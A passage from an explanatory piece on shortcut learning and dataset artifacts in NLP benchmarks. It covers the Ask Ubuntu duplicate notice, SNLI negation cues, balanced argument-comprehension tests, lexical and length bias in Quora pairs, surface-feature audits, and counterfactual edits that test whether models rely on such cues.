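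Real words are usually like the rare phrase. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, which gives it a productivity of 0.99 but a coverage of only about 0.004. The hypothesis-only classifiers must have combined many such words.

The duplicate notice is unusual because one phrase can raise accuracy well above chance. If half of the flagged Ask Ubuntu questions contain "Possible duplicate", the phrase has a productivity of about 0.83 and a coverage of 0.30 in a balanced set with random non-duplicates. The formula then gives the 70% calculated earlier for the bare rule. A builder who listed the phrases with the highest harmonic mean would probably see this one near the top.

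The copied title wouldn't show up in such a list because it differs in every pair. Finding it would require looking for long runs of words that both questions share.

### Argument comprehension, before and after balancing

Niven and Kao needed these measures because a model had done suspiciously well on a task. The task gives a program a claim, a reason and two warrants, which are assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

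In an earlier competition, all but one system had scored 60% or less on a task where guessing scores 50%. BERT's best run reached 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task, and its median over 20 runs was 71%.

The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. But in the test set it was correct only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so BERT must have used other cues too.

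Niven and Kao then hid parts of the input. They also built a balanced version of the data by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant is correct. A program that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times, and is right once and wrong once. These are BERT's best runs:

| What BERT read | Original test set | Balanced test set |
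|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 51.8% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 50.2% |

On the balanced set, the mean and median with the full input were both about 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

The balanced test is much better evidence for this than the partial-input scores. Niven and Kao add the gains from the reason (four points) and the claim (two points) to account for the whole gap between 71% and 77%. But these scores are the best of 20 runs in each condition, and scores varied a lot between runs. The balanced test doesn't depend on that sum, but a model that understood the arguments and often overlooked the negation in the claim would also score close to 50%. The result is also for a 2018 model that had only 1,210 training examples.

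The same method would work for duplicates. For each duplicate pair whose newer question has a notice, a builder could add a non-duplicate pair with the same newer question and a different older one. The phrase "Possible duplicate" would then occur equally often with both labels, and its productivity would fall to 0.5. The title in the notice would still match only the master question, so the builder would still have to delete the title.

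### Word cues in Quora pairs

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, looked for word cues in Quora's dataset and three others. They assume that no single word should predict whether two questions are duplicates. They asked whether models learn such associations and whether reweighting the data prevents it.

Their test for a trained model works as follows:

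1. Find the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in the training data, leaving out very common words.
2. Take the test pairs that contain any of these words, and sort them into "usual" pairs, which have the label that goes with the word, and "unusual" pairs, which don't. A pair with several of the words can be in both groups.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. A model that hasn't learned the associations should do equally well on both.
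4. Calculate how often a difference at least this large would arise if the model's errors were spread at random. This is the *p*-value.

They trained RoBERTa on the Quora pairs three times, and the largest *p*-value was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

They then weighted the training pairs so that thousands of words would occur about equally often with each label. On Quora, this covered 4,386 words and cut the average imbalance from 0.154 to 0.047. The 0.154 may exaggerate the problem. The paper's formula measures imbalance as the distance from an even split. Only about 37% of Quora's pairs are duplicates, so a word unrelated to the label would have an imbalance of 0.13. The caption to the results instead describes imbalance as the distance from each label's overall share, which would make the 0.154 more serious.

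The reweighting didn't remove the bias from the models. RoBERTa's *p*-values rose, which means weaker evidence of bias, but the largest was still only 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining bias could have come from the large amount of other text RoBERTa was trained on before the Quora pairs. To check, Serrano and colleagues trained LSTMs on the Quora pairs alone. The *p*-value was about 10⁻⁶³⁸ with the original data and 10⁻⁷⁶² with the reweighted data, so the evidence of bias was stronger after reweighting.

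One possible reason is that weighting can't add new examples. If a word occurs in 90 duplicates and 10 non-duplicates, heavier weights make those 10 pairs count for more, but the model still trains on only 10 different ones. Another is that the bias had moved from single words to word sequences. In a sample of 200 two-word sequences from the Quora data, the average imbalance rose slightly, from 0.215 to 0.224, after the single words were balanced. A model could learn the old associations through these sequences.

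These *p*-values show how confident one can be that a bias exists, not how large it is. With a test set as big as Quora's, a small difference can produce a tiny *p*-value. Unusual pairs could also be harder for other reasons, such as lower-quality labels, a possibility Serrano and colleagues mention. Even so, their result is a reason for caution about the method Zhang and colleagues used on the question counts, because balancing one set of features in the data doesn't guarantee that a model stops using them.

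### Length cues in Quora pairs

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Length Divergence Bias of Textual Matching Models*, examined a simpler cue, the difference in length between two texts divided by the length of the shorter one. A pair with 10 and 15 words gets (15 − 10) / 10 = 0.5. In Quora's dataset and three others, the share of matching pairs fell as this number rose.

To see how much models depended on it, they sorted the Quora test pairs into four groups by length difference and removed pairs until each group had the same share of duplicates. They also made a balanced training set in the same way and retrained the models on it. The BERT in this table is a very small version with two layers, and the other three models are older neural networks:

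| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training, original test | Balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid | 70.2% | 68.7% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| BiMPM | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| ESIM | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Small BERT | 83.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 84.2% |

With the original training data, all four models lost points on the balanced test, between 0.6 and 1.5. Length therefore probably helps them a little, but it is a minor cue compared with the notice or the question counts. After balanced training, the models lost less, between 0.4 and 0.6 points.

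MatchPyramid's gain of more than six points on the original test is harder to explain. If the balanced data had only stopped it from using length, its score there should have stayed the same or dropped. A poor first training run might explain the gain, since MatchPyramid had been far behind the others.

Jiang and colleagues also found that all four models recognized fewer duplicates when the two questions differed more in length, even on the balanced test. They see this as further evidence of the shortcut, but such duplicates may simply be harder to recognize because the longer question contains details that the shorter one lacks.

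### Six surface features

A test can also ignore individual words and measure only the form of a text. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, use six features: whether an answer begins with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges, its word count, its average word length and its share of distinct words. They train a logistic regression model on these features and measure how well it separates the labels. The model does not receive the question, and the features contain almost nothing about the subject.

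They applied it to 15 datasets, one of which was their own cleaned version of another. These were some of the AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Dataset | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Recognizing made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Recognizing made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a popular misconception | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Inference, hypothesis only | 0.641 |
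| SNLI | Inference, hypothesis only | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

HaluEval QA is a severe case. Its made-up answers, which a language model wrote, average 11.2 words, while its correct answers average 2.3. Without word count and the two related features, the AUC drops to 0.544. HaluBench has the same fault because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. BEIR seems to have acquired a similar fault by using CQADupStack's text without the cleaning step.

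On TruthfulQA, negation was the main cue. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. The cue is partly legitimate, because the questions are about misconceptions and "nothing happens" is often the truth. But a classifier can use it without knowing anything about the subject.

Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA with a procedure they call Audit-Prune:

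1. Train the six-feature model on the remaining pairs of answers and measure its AUC on pairs held out from training.
2. Find the pair that most reinforces the overall pattern, such as a true answer full of negations next to a false one without any, and remove it.
3. Repeat until the AUC is 0.53 or lower.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC above 0.53 again.

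This kept 476 of 790 pairs. The six-feature model's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%, but the procedure nearly guarantees such a drop because it removes pairs until those same features stop working. The effect on other models is more informative. The rankings of 14 language models on the cleaned and full sets had a correlation of 0.915. When random subsets of the same size replaced the cleaned set, the correlation averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 for 8% of them, so the cleaning changed the ranking little if at all.

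The group also trained nine classifiers to recognize true answers, first on the full dataset and then on the cleaned one. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length. Five of the nine did significantly better after training on the cleaned data. One based on Phi-3.5-mini went from 43.5% to 58.0%. On 131 ordinary pairs, none of the nine changed significantly. This is good evidence that classifiers learn the surface cues when they train on TruthfulQA, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that answers the questions without such training.

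*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to its own data, a set of responses written at five levels of warmth. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. The paper suggests requiring such a check before accepting a dataset of this kind.

These six features would be a poor choice for duplicate questions. A notice adds only about a dozen words to a question, so its effect on length would be hard to detect when bodies range from one line to several pages. A useful probe would instead use links, quoted blocks, leftover formatting and edit marks as features.

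### Searching for known phrases

If a builder already knows what a cue looks like, a text search is enough to find it. *SPARK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to filter science questions that a language model writes from research papers. It discards any question that matches one of 21 patterns, including "the paper", "provided text" and "the text states". The filter is meant to remove questions that make no sense without the paper, rather than to hide a label, but the method is easy to apply to duplicate-question datasets. A list for Stack Exchange could include "Possible duplicate" and the phrases that askers use when they explain why their question isn't one.

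Such a filter finds only the phrases on its list. Discarding the matches can also create a new cue. Suppose a balanced set has 500 duplicate pairs and 500 non-duplicate pairs. The notice appears in 250 of the duplicates and in 50 of the non-duplicates, because one of their questions duplicates some third question. If the builder discards only the 250 duplicate pairs with a notice, every remaining notice is in a non-duplicate pair, so the phrase now perfectly predicts the opposite label.

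Gururangan and colleagues describe the same problem in SNLI. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a predictor of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels rather than eliminating them. For the duplicate notice, deleting the text and keeping the pair is better still, because the asker never wrote the notice.

### Different causes, similar symptoms

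All these cases are examples of what researchers call shortcut learning, which isn't limited to text. Gururangan and colleagues cite studies in which systems that answer questions about pictures exploited biases in the data, and others in which models that locate an object from a description did well without the description. But the causes differ, and so do the repairs:

| Cause | Example | What exposes it | Repair |
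|---|---|---|---|
| Text added after labeling | Duplicate notice on Ask Ubuntu | One question alone, or phrase counts | Delete the text |
| Habits of the people who write examples | Negation in SNLI | Hypothesis alone, or word counts | Balance the wording across labels |
| Habits of a language model | Long made-up answers in HaluEval QA | Surface features | Rewrite or remove examples |
| Choice of pairs | Question counts on Quora | Features of the pair list, without text | Sample differently, or reweight |

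Of these cues, only the notice contains the label itself. A question that carries the master's title is in effect already labeled a duplicate, whereas "sleeping" in a hypothesis only makes a contradiction more likely. This is why one line of text could have such a large effect on Ask Ubuntu, while the effect in SNLI came from many of its writers' habits combined.

The boundary between writers' habits and the choice of pairs is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection bias can also produce the pattern in hypotheses, which is why they could use nearly the same weights for both problems. The notice isn't a case of selection bias, and deleting it would be simpler and more reliable than any weighting of the pairs.

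A labeling rule can also produce a cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a program must find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. In one of them, τ-bench, rerunning the attempt could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. The rest are labeled by convention, often at the point where the agent gave up. Where that convention is common, the rule "always pick the last step" is almost always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a confirmed step, the best result from position alone fell to nearly random. Stack Exchange's rule that a master question must have an answer could create a cue in the same way.

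### Does the model use the cue?

None of these dataset tests proves that a particular model relies on the cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this objection about the hypothesis-only results. A model given both the premise and the hypothesis may learn to use both, even though a model without the premise has to rely on the hypothesis.

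Gururangan and colleagues had tried to settle this by splitting the test sets. They called an example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right, and hard if not. On SNLI, the DIIN network scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But 72.7% is more than twice the majority baseline, and the hypothesis-only classifier got all of the hard examples wrong, so DIIN must have used the premises for many of them. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue.

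In a more direct test, the 2022 paper took examples that a partial-input model had labeled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became right. Models that read the full input often predicted the new label, even though the hypothesis still pointed to the old one. So a model trained on a dataset full of cues can still learn some of the real task.

The same approach can show that a model uses a cue. One changes only the cue and measures how the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with programs that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of an attempt and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. The paper also measures accuracy, because a judge may depend on a cue without following it to its new position.

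*MedQA-MM* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in medical benchmarks with images, records this difference case by case. For some cues, such as a mention of the patient's ethnicity, the researchers tested models on the same item before and after an edit. For others, such as a visible medical device that narrows down the diagnosis, they only observed the cue and labeled the case qualitative.

The notice experiment on Ask Ubuntu already changed only the notice, but it retrained the network each time. That shows how much a network can gain from the notice. To see how a trained network uses it, one could leave the network alone and edit the test pairs in four ways:

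1. **Remove** the notice from duplicates. If the network now rejects many of them, it needed the notice to recognize them.
2. **Insert** a notice with the older question's title into non-duplicates. If the network accepts them, the notice outweighs the rest of the text.
3. **Swap** the title in a real notice for that of an unrelated question. If the network still accepts the pair, the phrase "Possible duplicate" may be enough. If it doesn't, the title probably mattered more.
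4. **Insert a neutral sentence** of the same length as a control, since any unfamiliar text might change some answers.

Suppose a network rejects 90 of 100 non-duplicates, but only 30 when the false notice is added and 88 when the neutral sentence is added instead. The notice lowers the count by 60. Adding a sentence accounts for about two of those changes, and the notice's content accounts for most of the other 58.

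Testing for the pairing pattern on Quora needs a different experiment, because the pattern isn't in the text of any one pair. A tester could pick rare questions at random, add several non-duplicate pairs to the training file for a random half of them, and retrain the network. If the network then gave lower scores to new pairs containing those questions than to new pairs containing the other half, it would have learned something from the pairings. Because the half was chosen at random, differences in wording or length couldn't explain the result, as they still could when Zhang and colleagues paired each question with itself.
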